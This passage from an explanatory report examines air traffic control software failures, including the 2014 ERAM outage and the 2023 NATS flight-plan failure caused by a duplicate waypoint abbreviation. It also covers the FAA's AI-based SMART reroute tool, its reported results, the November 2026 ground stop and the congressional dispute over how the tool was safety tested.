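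An early report, AIN's *Was U-2 Behind L.A. Center Computer Glitch?* (2014), said the center's primary and backup computers failed at the same time. Controllers could still see aircraft on a separate backup display, but had to use paper slips and phone neighboring centers to pass on each flight's plan. Nate Pair, who led the controllers' union at the center, told the Associated Press (2014) that this manual process was harder than normal but worked. He said the center stopped traffic because nobody knew what was causing the failure.

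ERAM was working again after 46 minutes. Los Angeles International Airport alone had 27 cancellations, 212 delays and 27 diversions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA* (2014). Reuters reported no accidents or injuries, though aircraft could still have come too close together.

The FAA then made altitude compulsory in every flight plan, which removes this trigger, and gave ERAM more memory, which lets it cope with a larger calculation. Neither change guarantees that one oversized plan can't interrupt all the others. Security experts told Reuters that a limit on data per flight was reasonable, but that exceeding it shouldn't make the whole system useless. One of them, Dan Kaminsky, thought other kinds of flight plan might have similar or worse effects.

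By 2018 the FAA was planning to retire the separate display because it was incompatible with ERAM upgrades. The agency had not yet determined whether ERAM's own two channels would be enough.

### Two places called DVL

The British outage began at 08:32 on a public holiday, one of the busiest days of the year. An independent panel investigated it for the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's aviation regulator. The panel's report, *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), traced the outage to a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly whose plan fully complied with international rules.

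EUROCONTROL checks plans for flights in Europe, adds waypoints and sends the result to each country on the route. In Britain, a NATS program called FPRSA-R picks out the British part and passes it to the system that displays flight data to controllers. The airline's plan for the Paris flight listed an airway across the English Channel but not the points along it, so EUROCONTROL's software filled them in. FPRSA-R therefore had both the airline's short list of points and EUROCONTROL's longer one.

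It first found the point where the flight would enter British airspace, called APSOV. It then searched the longer list for an exit point, and accepted a point only if it was also on the airline's list.

| Candidate exit point | On the airline's list? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SITET | No | Rejected |
| ETRAT | No | Rejected |
| DVL (Deauville, France) | Yes, but as Devils Lake, North Dakota | Accepted |

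Deauville and Devils Lake share the abbreviation DVL. The flight was due over Devils Lake almost six hours before it reached APSOV, so FPRSA-R had built a route that left Britain before entering it. The program detected the contradiction but had no way to resolve it. As designed, it disconnected itself from the controllers' system so that it couldn't send them corrupt data. The backup took over, received the same plan, made the same match and disconnected too. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds.

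More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share an abbreviation with another, and the aviation industry has long known about the problem. NATS found in its own investigation that six conditions had to occur together to stop FPRSA-R, including one duplicate on each side of British airspace and a true exit point missing from the airline's list. The Paris flight had operated before without trouble because its exact route changed from day to day.

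### Rare plans and a lost check

FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million plans over five years before it received this one. The combination is therefore extremely rare in any single plan, but at about three million plans a year, a rate of one in 15 million would produce one about every five years.

The same arithmetic explains why large-scale testing missed the flaw. In 2021, NATS ran more than 400,000 plans through a new version of the software. If one plan in 15 million has the combination that triggers the failure, a random sample of that size has less than a 3 percent chance of including one. Testers would have had to build such a plan deliberately, for example by trying every pair of duplicate names on either side of Britain.

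NATS's design guide described a route search that would have ruled out any exit point before the entry point, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that step when it wrote the code. The panel said it would have expected testing by the supplier and NATS to confirm that the code matched the design. NATS argued that nobody could test every combination.

In June 2024, after the panel had finished its report, a NATS engineer ran the Paris plan through the original 2018 software. That version made the same error but then detected that the result was invalid, set the plan aside for staff to process by hand and continued with the rest. In 2020, the same plan would probably have taken someone a few minutes of typing. Frequentis Comsoft had left out the check for invalid results when it rewrote much of the program in 2021 to support free route airspace over Scotland. NATS hadn't known that the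 check existed, so it had no reason to test for it in the new version.

### Why the backup was no help

NATS kept the primary and backup systems in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds. This protects well against equipment failure. If each machine independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking on a given day, both would break on the same day about once in a million days. But the machines ran the same software, so a flight plan that stopped one would also stop the other.

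A backup with different software might have kept working. NATS has this kind of backup for its most critical systems, such as radar and radio, but considered it too expensive to develop and test one for flight plans. Neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of any air traffic control provider that had one.

Setting the bad plan aside would have been much less disruptive than stopping the program, but NATS gave the panel several reasons for stopping. The error prevented the program from finishing the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue, and the program couldn't determine whether there was one bad plan or many. Frequentis Comsoft, the supplier, added that later messages amend earlier ones, so losing one could corrupt the rest. The panel still thought the design should have isolated the plan. With hindsight, the supplier agreed that the backup shouldn't have received a plan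 that had already stopped the primary.

The 2018 version of the software did what NATS had described as impractical, which strengthens the panel's case. NATS's concern about many bad flight plans is reasonable, but a program could address it by setting the first one aside and stopping only if several more failed soon afterwards.

### Four hours of data and 60 plans an hour

At 08:32 controllers still had data for flights due in the next four hours, which their system always held. The data started going out of date at once as flights changed their routes, levels and departure times, and staff had to enter these changes and any new plans by hand.

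FPRSA-R typically processed 700 to 800 plans an hour at busy times, while staff could enter about 60 by hand. NATS had seven terminals for manual entry, but a single printer supplied all the incoming data, in a format that staff had to translate as they typed. They gave priority to aircraft already in the air, since a controller can't safely handle a flight without knowing where it is going.

NATS therefore had to cut traffic well before the stored data ran out.

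| Time | Event | Limit, flights per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Automatic processing stops | – |
| 11:00 | First restrictions, about 75% of expected demand | 360 |
| 12:30 | Tighter restrictions | 60 |
| 12:32 | Stored data runs out | 60 |
| 13:00 | Tightest restrictions | 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 15:24 | NATS starts easing restrictions | – |
| 18:03 | Last restriction ends | – |

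The limits didn't apply to flights already in the air or to departures from outside the European region, and staff exempted another 365 flights one by one.

According to NATS, storing more data would have helped little because after about two hours there are too many changes to enter by hand. NATS estimated that reaching 80 percent of the software's capacity would require about 200 more staff on a round-the-clock roster for the busiest seven months of the year, at a cost of £10.75 million annually. More staff would also make more typing errors. The panel agreed that hiring them wasn't justified, but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements.

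### Why diagnosis took four hours

The flight plan stayed at the front of a queue in the system that fed FPRSA-R. That system removed a plan only after FPRSA-R confirmed processing it, and FPRSA-R never confirmed this one. Each time engineers restored the connection, the queue delivered the same plan and FPRSA-R stopped again.

Staff had created a second queue to hold back incoming plans, so they thought nothing was reaching FPRSA-R. They therefore ruled out a single bad plan as the cause and looked for a more complicated fault. The program's log recorded that something had gone wrong but didn't name the flight.

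The engineer needed for a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. The restarts didn't work either. NATS called in its own specialist on the system after more than three hours, and the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, after more than four. Frequentis Comsoft had built both FPRSA-R and the system that fed it. Its engineers found a way to isolate the flight plan within about 20 minutes, before anyone understood what was wrong with it. A password problem then added to the delay.

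NATS called the supplier at 12:39, and automatic processing resumed an hour and 48 minutes later. If NATS had called at 09:30 and the remaining work had taken as long, processing would have resumed at about 11:20, before the severe restrictions. This estimate is optimistic, because the supplier said that NATS's earlier work had helped it rule out other causes. But NATS concluded that an earlier call would most likely have shortened the outage. Its staff had followed the escalation procedure, which set no time limits, and no single person was in charge of the whole incident.

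### Safe flights and stranded passengers

NATS checked its radar data, safety reports and other records and found no flight safety events resulting from the outage. The panel also knew of none and called this a significant achievement by the staff. The finding covers a single day on which NATS had cut traffic to protect its controllers, so it supports the decision to restrict flights. It doesn't show that controllers could have worked safely with poor data at normal traffic levels.

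The disruption was large by comparison. EUROCONTROL counted 5,592 flights in British airspace that day, 26 percent fewer than the 7,536 NATS had forecast. Some of the missing flights were canceled and others went around Britain. Another 575 flights left almost two hours late on average. The CAA estimated that the outage affected more than 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 whose flights were canceled and 95,000 who waited more than three hours. Some passengers didn't get home until the end of the week.

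A few passengers suffered harm that doesn't appear in flight safety records. Some had packed their medication in suitcases they couldn't reach, and a disabled woman who waited days for a flight from Portugal still hadn't fully recovered months later. NATS acknowledged that restricting flights moves risk from the air to the ground.

The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. Airlines bore about £65 million of this, while NATS faced a penalty of about £1.8 million for missing its performance targets.

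### What the panel recommended

The panel made 34 recommendations, many of them about how airlines and airports treat stranded passengers. It asked NATS to review its software testing and its use of identical backups, and to match on-site engineering staff to the level of traffic. NATS had based its engineering roster on planned maintenance, so it treated a busy public holiday as a quiet day for staffing.

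The panel also wanted earlier warnings. NATS contacted EUROCONTROL about restrictions more than two hours after the failure, and some regional airports learned of the problem from BBC News. NATS worried that warning people about faults it might soon fix would cause unnecessary disruption, but airlines and airports told the panel they would rather be told. The panel recommended regular joint rehearsals too.

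The CAA had not audited the 2021 rewrite or any other upgrade to FPRSA-R, because it considered them unlikely to create significant safety risks. Judging by this outage, it was right about safety, but its assessment did not cover how traffic would be affected if staff had to work by hand. The panel recommended that the CAA give more weight to this effect when choosing which systems to audit.

NATS filtered out similar plans immediately, and in September 2023 it installed a permanent fix that stops the program from looking for an exit before the entry point. After learning about the lost check, the CAA said it would work with NATS to make sure FPRSA-R could also keep running after unforeseen errors.

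### What carries over to software that learns

Software that learns from data can also receive a valid input that nobody tested. A combination that occurs once in 15 million plans is unlikely to be in the training data. Two copies of the same trained model will generally make the same mistake, as the two copies of FPRSA-R did. Even two different models may make the same mistake if they learned from the same records.

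Retraining a model can also remove a useful behavior that nobody wrote down, as the 2021 rewrite did. Developers can rerun a collection of difficult cases after every change, but this protects only the behavior those cases cover.

Reroute tools also need a manual fallback, although losing one should be less serious than losing flight plan processing. Every flight needs a plan, but traffic managers can work without a reroute tool by using miles-in-trail spacing and ground stops. How well they cope depends on whether the facility has kept enough people who can plan reroutes manually. If the software prepares 100 reroutes in an hour and a traffic manager needs six minutes for each, one person could prepare only ten in that time.

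NATS could rerun the flight plan that caused the failure, find the missing step and add it. This kind of repair is harder with a trained model, which may have no equivalent step to correct, and retraining it to handle one case can change its output in others. Changes in traffic or procedures can make both fixed rules and NASA's reroute models outdated, but engineers can read a fixed rule and see its assumptions.

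The biggest difference is that FPRSA-R stopped when it failed, while a model that recommends reroutes will usually give an answer whether or not it has seen a similar situation before. FPRSA-R stopped because it found a route that left the country before entering it, which is impossible. If the other DVL had been farther along the route instead of in North Dakota, the exit would have come after the entry, and the program might have sent controllers a false route without raising an alarm. Engineers can add fixed rules to block impossible recommendations from a model, such as a route through closed airspace, but a possible route that sends too many aircraft into one sector would pass those checks.

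The flaw in FPRSA-R did no known harm for about two years, then became obvious in 20 seconds. By contrast, a reroute tool that underestimates a sector's traffic by two aircraft could add to the workload of that sector's controllers every stormy afternoon without setting off an alarm. Traffic managers would find the error only by comparing the tool's predictions with the number of aircraft that entered the sector.

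## The FAA's SMART tool: how it works and what it has done

The FAA went from choosing a supplier for SMART to using it nationwide in under five months. Bloomberg Law's *Palantir, Thales Among Companies Competing on FAA AI Tool* (2026) reported that three companies were competing to build the tool in April 2026: Palantir, which sells data analysis software; Thales, a French aerospace and defense group; and Air Space Intelligence (ASI), whose Flyways software helps Alaska Airlines dispatchers plan routes.

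In May, Thales and ASI described a limited role for the tool. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) reported that the tool would use information such as airline schedules to reduce congestion before it occurs. Controllers would keep making the second-by-second decisions, and one participant said the project wasn't focused on "safety critical functions".

The FAA announced on June 22 that it had picked ASI. The 12-year contract is worth nearly $876 million and covers SMART and a larger system, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), according to FedScoop's *FAA brings on AI, software partner for ATC modernization* (2026). ASI said it would fully deploy both within 24 months.

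The government's announcements differ on how finished the software was. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy says he is thrilled to begin "developing" the two platforms in the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), but "deploying" them in the U.S. Department of Transportation's otherwise nearly identical *MODERN SKIES* (2026). ASI's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, called the technology "commercially proven", which suggests the company adapted software it already had. Neither announcement explains how much of SMART comes from Flyways.

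SMART went into use 13 weeks later, on September 21, starting with flights at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. The FAA added the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October (Hurt (2026), *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*). On November 10 it extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centers, although more than two dozen members of Congress had asked for a pause (Pope (2026), *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*).

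### The system underneath

FMDS, which is due to replace the decades-old Traffic Flow Management System, will be the main software at the Command Center. It will combine flight plans, airline schedules and live aircraft positions to estimate how much traffic is coming and how much each area can handle. Traffic managers there will use it to change flights' departure times and routes.

The FAA's complaint about the current arrangement is partly that weather, airport capacity and other data sit in separate systems, so staff work with many displays and spreadsheets. Putting the data in one place could save traffic managers time even if the new predictions are no better than the old ones. An evaluation of SMART's AI would have to count that benefit separately, because it would come from ordinary software engineering.

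In June the FAA described SMART as "an enhancement within FMDS" that would use the larger system's data. SMART seems to have gone into use before FMDS. ASI set itself a mid-2028 deadline to finish both systems, and the November accounts by Pope and Hurt describe only SMART in use. If the old system is still running, traffic managers issue their delay programs and required reroutes as before, and SMART gives them additional advice.

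### Months ahead or the same afternoon

Public descriptions of SMART cover very different kinds of planning. According to the June announcements, the software would find delays and spare airspace "days, weeks, and even months in advance". Shortly before the launch, Airways Magazine's *FAA's SMART Rollout Targets Congestion Before Aircraft Leave the Gate* described a tool for rebalancing schedules before flights push back. By November, officials were mostly talking about reroutes around that day's weather.

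| Task | Described by | Results reported by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding schedule conflicts up to months ahead | FAA, June | None |
| Rebalancing schedules before flights leave the gate | Airways Magazine, September | None |
| Recommending reroutes on the day | Pope and Hurt, November | More than 200 flights rerouted |

These tasks need different information. If an airport can take 40 landings an hour and airlines have scheduled 46 between five and six o'clock, software can spot the conflict months ahead from the timetable alone. Moving six flights would fix it in good weather, though someone would have to decide which airlines' flights to move. If a thunderstorm is going to cut the airport to 20 landings an hour, traffic managers learn of it only a few hours ahead, from weather forecasts.

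Same-day rerouting is the only part of SMART known to be operating, because it is the only part with published results. SMART may also advise on departure times, since Pope refers to "scheduling recommendations", but neither the FAA nor the airlines have reported how many flights were rescheduled as a result.

According to the June announcements, FMDS would handle "highly localized flight reroutes around severe weather", while SMART would coordinate schedules and routes before departure. The FAA may have since moved this rerouting to SMART, or it may be using the name SMART for whatever parts of ASI's software are ready. Either way, success with same-day reroutes isn't evidence that the software can find schedule conflicts months ahead.

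### From 200 data streams to a decision

SMART uses about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how the FAA counts streams. If it counts each en route center's staffing separately, for example, staffing alone accounts for 22.

Specialists at a SMART center in the Washington area review the results and choose what to recommend to the Command Center in Warrenton, which passes the recommendations to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace. According to Pope, local managers then decide whether to act. According to Hurt and ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026), controllers decide. Pope's version fits the usual division of work better, because a controller busy separating aircraft can't also evaluate a route across several centers. If the facility accepts a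 reroute, it goes to the airline, which can still decline it.

Suppose the SMART center, the Command Center, the local facility and the airline each need ten minutes for their step. The specialists would have to start on a recommendation 85 minutes before departure to meet the dispatcher's 45-minute deadline for changing a flight plan.

Someone also has to enter the new route by hand or in another program. Duffy said that SMART is not connected to the en route centers' ERAM system or to STARS, its equivalent for approach controllers (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). The lack of a connection keeps a faulty recommendation from changing a flight's route by itself, but staff may have to work across separate systems, as they did in NASA's Texas trials.

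With SMART, the Command Center forwards advice that a local manager can refuse, whereas it has the final say on ordinary required reroutes that cross several centers. Neither Pope nor Hurt explains what happens if a SMART route crosses two centers and only one accepts it.

### What the FAA has disclosed about the software

According to the FAA, SMART's "AI-supported engine" combines airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other constraints. The software then predicts traffic flows, potential conflicts and where congestion or weather could cause trouble. The June announcements don't specify the type of model, the data ASI trained it on, the accuracy of its forecasts or whether SMART uses the same machine-learning modules as Flyways.

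The missing details matter because SMART could have the same flaws as other reroute tools, such as sending too many flights through one sector or favoring routes that a facility no longer wants. The FAA could provide some of these details without revealing ASI's code by publishing how many aircraft SMART predicted for each sector and how many entered it.

SMART might find better routes by using gaps in storms that the FAA's current method blocks off. According to a government fact sheet quoted by ABC News, the FAA currently blocks off bad weather in "large, rectangular boxes", while storms are "often irregular in shape, with narrow gaps or corridors". Rebecca Guy, the FAA's chief technology officer, told Hurt that SMART's better weather information sometimes shows that flights can use airspace the older system would have ruled out.

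For example, if a line of storms 100 nautical miles long and 20 wide runs from southwest to northeast, the smallest box with north–south sides that contains it is about 85 miles on each side. The storms cover 2,000 of the box's 7,200 square miles, so 72 percent of the box is clear, though pilots would want to stay well away from the storms' edges.

The fact sheet overstates the contrast. When traffic managers draw a box, they usually limit the number of flights that enter it rather than close it. Routing flights through the gaps also makes the forecast more important, because a large box leaves room for errors in the storms' predicted positions. If a gap is 20 miles wide and its forecast speed is off by five knots, after two hours the gap will be ten miles from its predicted position, and a flight aimed at the middle would arrive at the edge of a storm.

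SMART could be better than the airlines' own tools at sharing a gap among airlines, because the FAA can see every airline's flights and decide how many to send through the gap. The FAA hasn't described how SMART's specialists would divide the places.

### 180 reroutes in 50 days

On November 10 the FAA said that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is 3.6 flights a day over the 50 days since the launch, compared with about 45,000 flights a day nationwide. The reported savings total 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons.

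SMART's rate of reroutes was roughly ten times that of NASA's first Texas trial, in which air traffic staff approved about one every three days. Its average saving is close to the eight or nine minutes that NASA reported. Comparing the 30 hours saved with the $876 million contract would be unfair, because the contract also pays for FMDS, and the FAA has to replace its old system whether or not SMART saves any time.

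The fuel figure suggests that flights may have saved some of the ten minutes on the ground. Eighty gallons of jet fuel weigh about 540 pounds, or 54 pounds for each minute saved. At the rates NASA's researchers used for taxiing and airborne aircraft in Dallas, flights would have saved a little under five minutes in the air and a little over five on the ground. Hurt reports all ten as flight time, which could also be right if many of the flights were on smaller jets that burn less fuel.

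The number of SMART reroutes varies widely around the daily average. Delta told Hurt that 29 of its flights took SMART reroutes around weather in Atlanta on November 4. Guy put the national total at "more than 200" around the same time, so those flights may have accounted for about one in seven of all SMART reroutes. On many other days, SMART may have rerouted no flights.

It isn't entirely clear which flights the FAA counted. If 180 of the 200 or so were in the Washington area, Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville together accounted for perhaps a few dozen, and most of those could have come on November 4. But the FAA's best-known example is a flight from Tampa to Dallas, which does not pass near Washington. Either that flight is not one of the 180, or the "Washington area" figure includes flights elsewhere.

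### Ten minutes compared with what

The Tampa flight reportedly saved 42 minutes. The two cities are about 800 nautical miles apart, a flight of less than two hours at 450 knots. At that speed, a plane covers 315 nautical miles in 42 minutes, so the flight must otherwise have faced a very long detour, a long wait on the ground, or some of each. The saving depends heavily on which of these the FAA used for comparison, and on whether the flight would actually have been rerouted or delayed that way.

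The time SMART saves depends on the route it is compared with. In a hypothetical example, a flight's normal route takes 120 minutes, but a storm has led the FAA to require a reroute that takes 145. SMART finds a 130-minute route, which saves 15 minutes compared with the required reroute. Without SMART, a controller would have noticed the weather clearing and offered a shortcut partway along the detour, for a total of 136 minutes, so SMART saves 6 minutes compared with what would have happened otherwise.

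| Compared with | Flying time | Saving from SMART's 130-minute route |
|---|---|---|
| The required reroute | 145 min | 15 min |
| What the flight would have flown without SMART | 136 min | 6 min |
| The normal route in good weather | 120 min | −10 min |

The middle row is the tool's true effect, and the only one that nobody can look up in a flight plan. Pope, Hurt and ABC News report the FAA's average without explaining how the FAA calculated it. If the FAA compared each new route with the one it replaced, the average probably includes some time that controllers would have saved without the tool. American's trial of Dynamic Weather Routes had the same problem.

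The FAA could measure the effect directly by having SMART record all its recommendations but show staff only a random half. If delays had a standard deviation of 20 minutes and staff accepted every recommendation they saw, about 63 flights in each half would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-minute reduction. SMART has already rerouted more flights than that. The FAA would need more flights than this estimate because one storm affects many at once, and it would have to exclude from the test any reroutes meant to keep a sector from getting too full.

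### Rejections, other flights and staff time

Atlanta is the only place with a published acceptance rate. FAA facilities there accepted 50 of 58 recommendations (86 percent), according to Delta, apparently on the same day as the 29 reroutes. The rate in NASA's first Texas trial was 37 percent.

The two rates aren't quite comparable. In Texas, airlines sent their requests straight to air traffic staff, whereas the Atlanta facilities received only the suggestions that the SMART center and the Command Center forwarded. If the specialists had discarded another 100 suggestions that morning, only 50 of the software's 158 suggestions, or 32 percent, would have been accepted. A high acceptance rate could mean that the recommendations were good or that local managers didn't have time to check them during the storm. Also, Delta strongly supports the tool and chose which day to report.

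Routes that cross several centers could be rejected more often. If three centers had to agree and each independently accepted 86 percent of routes, only 64 percent would get through.

The FAA's averages cover only the rerouted flights. Each reroute frees a place in the crowded area, which could help other flights, and NASA's estimates for Texas included such gains. But rerouted flights could also delay others by crowding the sectors they enter. If Delta's 29 flights all went around the same side of the storm within three hours, the sectors there received almost ten extra aircraft an hour. The southern sector in the earlier storm example could take only ten an hour. The published results don't include sector counts, so nobody outside the FAA can tell whether SMART relieved congestion on November 4 or moved it to other sectors.

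FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said in June that the new software would ease controllers' workload. That is plausible for reroutes that a dispatcher files well before departure, since these take no radio time. But staff have to review the recommendations. If the SMART center, the Command Center and the local facility each spent three minutes on each of the 58 recommendations in Atlanta, the reviews would take almost nine hours of staff time. At the average saving of ten minutes, the 50 recommendations that facilities accepted would have saved a little over eight hours of flying, assuming one flight for each. An airliner's time costs far more than a traffic manager's, so the reviews could still be worthwhile. However, about three of the nine hours would fall on the local facility during a storm, when it is busiest. The FAA has published no workload ratings or counts of phone calls that would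 show whether the software eases workload.

### The ground stop of November 13

Three days after the national rollout, the FAA stopped almost all departures in the country. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 en route centers, according to Hanson (2026) in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. Controllers received inconsistent radar data and had trouble communicating with aircraft, though they never completely lost radar or communications. The ground stop began at around 3:54, when more than 3,500 aircraft were in the air.

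Bedford later told a House committee that the FAA knew only that the system was overloaded and that lives would be at risk if it failed (Mitchell (2026), *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic*). Duffy decided to stop traffic. The FAA exempted medical flights, critical cargo and law enforcement. At least 827 flights had diverted by 7:05 p.m., and the FAA lifted the ground stop at 8:15 p.m.

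The ground stop was the longest nationwide one since September 11, 2001. The FAA counted about 12,462 canceled flights but cautioned that the ground stop didn't directly cause all of them. Reuters' *L3Harris blames router ‘incompatibility’ in US ground stop* (2026) reported that the disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days.

### A router in Arkansas

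The outage started in the network that carries radar data and radio calls between FAA facilities. The contractor L3Harris runs the network and is replacing its old copper lines with fiber. On the day of the outage, an L3Harris technician was installing a new router at a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. The first attempt had failed, and according to Bedford's testimony, the technician forced the second one through.

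The network then received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overwhelmed older equipment that still uses 1980s telephone technology. The FAA's early findings pointed to El Dorado and to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas. Once L3Harris blocked both sites, the network stabilized.

The installation of a new device triggered the flood, which the old equipment couldn't handle. Officials gave only part of this explanation on the evening of the outage. They blamed aging equipment, and Duffy said that recently installed digital equipment had kept working.

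The companies and the government still disagree about whose fault it was. L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and said a recent change from copper to fiber had made it worse. It has asked a router manufacturer for a software change. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the new device, said the device worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it and that L3Harris's request for new software was not addressed to HPE. Burke (2026) reported HPE's response in *L3Harris Technologies*, which also covers Bedford's comments. Bedford said on December 1 that a "bad installation and a bad configuration" had exposed a design flaw. He said three elements had to combine at the same moment, and neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed the flaw before.

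The next day Duffy blamed L3Harris at a Senate hearing but conceded that the FAA's oversight had fallen short, according to Rose and Martínez (2026) in *Sean Duffy blames contractor for nationwide ground stop*. His department has asked its inspector general to investigate the company, according to ABC News in *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026).

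As with the British flight plan, the FAA had little warning, because it had installed 68 similar devices without a problem. If one installation in 1,000 had the combination that caused the flood, 68 in a row would still succeed 93 percent of the time. At that rate, about two of the 2,000 router replacements in the program Bedford has described would cause an outage. The FAA has since switched off the function involved on more than 60 other devices and stopped installing new ones.

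### Why SMART wasn't the cause

Because of the timing, reporters asked about SMART that evening. Duffy answered that there was "no possible way" SMART could have caused the outage, since it only makes recommendations and isn't connected to ERAM or STARS. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said investigators had found no sign of a cyberattack or interference by AI. ASI also denied that SMART, its other products or its integration with the FAA had caused the outage.

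Duffy was right, but the reason he gave didn't rule out SMART. The failure was in the telecommunications network, which a program can overload without being connected to ERAM or STARS. SMART takes in 200 streams of data, so it was reasonable to ask whether any of them added to the load. Officials also gave these assurances before anyone had found the cause. The better evidence is that investigators later traced the flood to two sites, and the network recovered after L3Harris blocked them. None of the explanations from the FAA, L3Harris or HPE involves SMART.

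The ground stop will still make SMART harder to evaluate. The tool had been in use nationwide for only three days when it began, airlines took another three days to recover, and the Thanksgiving rush started the following week. Comparing national delays before and after November 10 would mostly measure the effects of those events. It would be more useful to compare similar storms over the same center with and without SMART, especially if the FAA also counted how many aircraft entered the sectors along the new routes.

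## The dispute over SMART's safety testing, and the rules that apply

Since October, House Democrats have been asking the FAA to show how it tested SMART before using it on live traffic. Their questions involve the FAA's safety risk management process, its procedure for putting new systems into service, and a White House memorandum on government use of AI. The FAA's main reply is that people decide whether to follow the software's advice.

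### How the FAA approves a change

Safety risk management is the FAA's documented process for finding hazards in a change to the air traffic system and accepting or reducing their risk. It covers new procedures, equipment and software. Staff first check whether a change could affect safety. If it could, a panel describes the change, identifies the hazards, analyzes how each could cause harm, rates the risks and decides what to do about them. The panel includes people who will use the system.

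The rating combines how serious the harm would be with how often it is likely to happen. The FAA can't make a high-risk change until it has reduced the risk. A manager signs a document accepting lower risks, and staff monitor whether the panel's estimates were right.

One hazard for SMART might be a reroute that sends too many flights into a sector during a storm. The panel would list possible causes, such as a late weather feed, and the protections already in place. The protections include the sector's alert value, the local traffic manager's right to refuse, and the controller's duty to put separation first. The panel would then estimate how often an overload could happen despite all of them.

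The estimate depends heavily on how much of the bad advice the panel assumes reviewers will catch. Suppose the software makes one seriously bad recommendation every ten days. If reviewers catch 99 percent of these, one gets through about every three years, compared with one every 50 days if they catch 80 percent. The experiments on automation bias suggest that the panel should measure the reviewers' catch rate instead of assuming it.

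The process doesn't exempt software that only gives advice, for good reasons. In 2018, for example, the FAA disabled pre-departure reroute because of a misleading printed strip, even though a controller still issued every clearance. United also did a safety risk assessment before it approved NASA's reroute tool, which only makes suggestions.

An in-service decision is a separate step in the FAA's process for buying systems. It authorizes the agency to deploy a system in live operations, based on test results, the safety assessment, training and the readiness of the facilities. The FAA normally tries a new system at one or a few sites before making this decision.

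The FAA could therefore have launched SMART in Washington before an in-service decision if it was treating the area as a test site. It would be harder to argue that the national expansion in November is also a test. The FAA might instead plan a single decision for FMDS, the larger system that SMART belongs to, but ASI's deadline for finishing FMDS is mid-2028. Whether SMART only gives advice makes little difference here, because the FAA bought it and staff are using it on live flights.

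### The White House memorandum

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that certain listed uses are high-impact, including "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit", as quoted in the October 9 letter from House Democrats to the FAA and the Department of Transportation (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026).

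For high-impact AI, an agency must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, have someone independent review it, and train the people who will use the system. An agency can decide that a listed use isn't high-impact, or waive a requirement, but must put its reasons in writing.

The FAA could argue that SMART falls outside the definition. SMART plans traffic rather than controlling it, and several people consider each recommendation before a flight changes its route. In addition, the list entry that mentions traffic control systems is about their safety-critical functions, and a participant in the bidding said in May that the project wasn't focused on those.

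The opposing argument is that advice can be a principal basis for a decision even when a person makes it. On the one day with published figures, Atlanta facilities accepted 86 percent of the recommendations they received. SMART's output was the main basis for those decisions if local managers only looked for obvious problems, but it was one source among several if they checked each route against their own weather displays and sector forecasts. The FAA hasn't described what staff do with the recommendations.

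The memorandum also lets agencies run small, temporary pilot programs without meeting every requirement. The FAA might have relied on this exception in September, when SMART covered three airports, but a tool covering all 22 en route centers would be hard to describe as a small pilot.

Since traffic control systems are on the list, the Department of Transportation should have either the test and assessment records or a written explanation of why it didn't need them. The lawmakers asked for whichever exists, and providing it would quickly settle part of the dispute, even if people disagreed with the department's reasoning.

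### From the launch to the November letter

Airlines raised doubts first. Politico reported on September 18, three days before the launch, that the FAA's push to introduce the tool had alarmed them. According to the October 9 letter, which cites the report, airline industry officials thought SMART was not yet "ready to immediately transform flight operations". They doubted its readiness but didn't necessarily consider it dangerous. At least one large airline was positive after using it, since Delta publicized its results from Atlanta in November.

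On the day SMART launched, Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat whose Virginia district is next to Washington, called on the FAA to suspend it. He said the agency hadn't consulted or trained controllers, according to Belmore (2026) in *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool*. Other critics said SMART wouldn't solve the bigger problems with air traffic control, Rose (2026) reported in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*.

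In a letter on October 9, more than two dozen House Democrats asked the FAA to pause SMART and answer a long list of questions by October 19. Representative April McClain Delaney of Maryland, who co-led the letter, also wanted the agency to "explain who is accountable when something goes wrong". The signers were especially unhappy about the choice of Washington, where an Army helicopter and an airliner collided in January 2025, killing 67 people. In May, senators questioned FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford about the agency's progress on 35 safety recommendations that followed the collision, according to AAAE's *Hearing Report* (2026).

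SMART doesn't separate aircraft, so it couldn't directly cause or prevent a collision like that one. It is still reasonable to ask about the choice of Washington. A region whose controllers and procedures are already under scrutiny may be a poor place to introduce a new system, though the FAA could argue that better planning would help most there.

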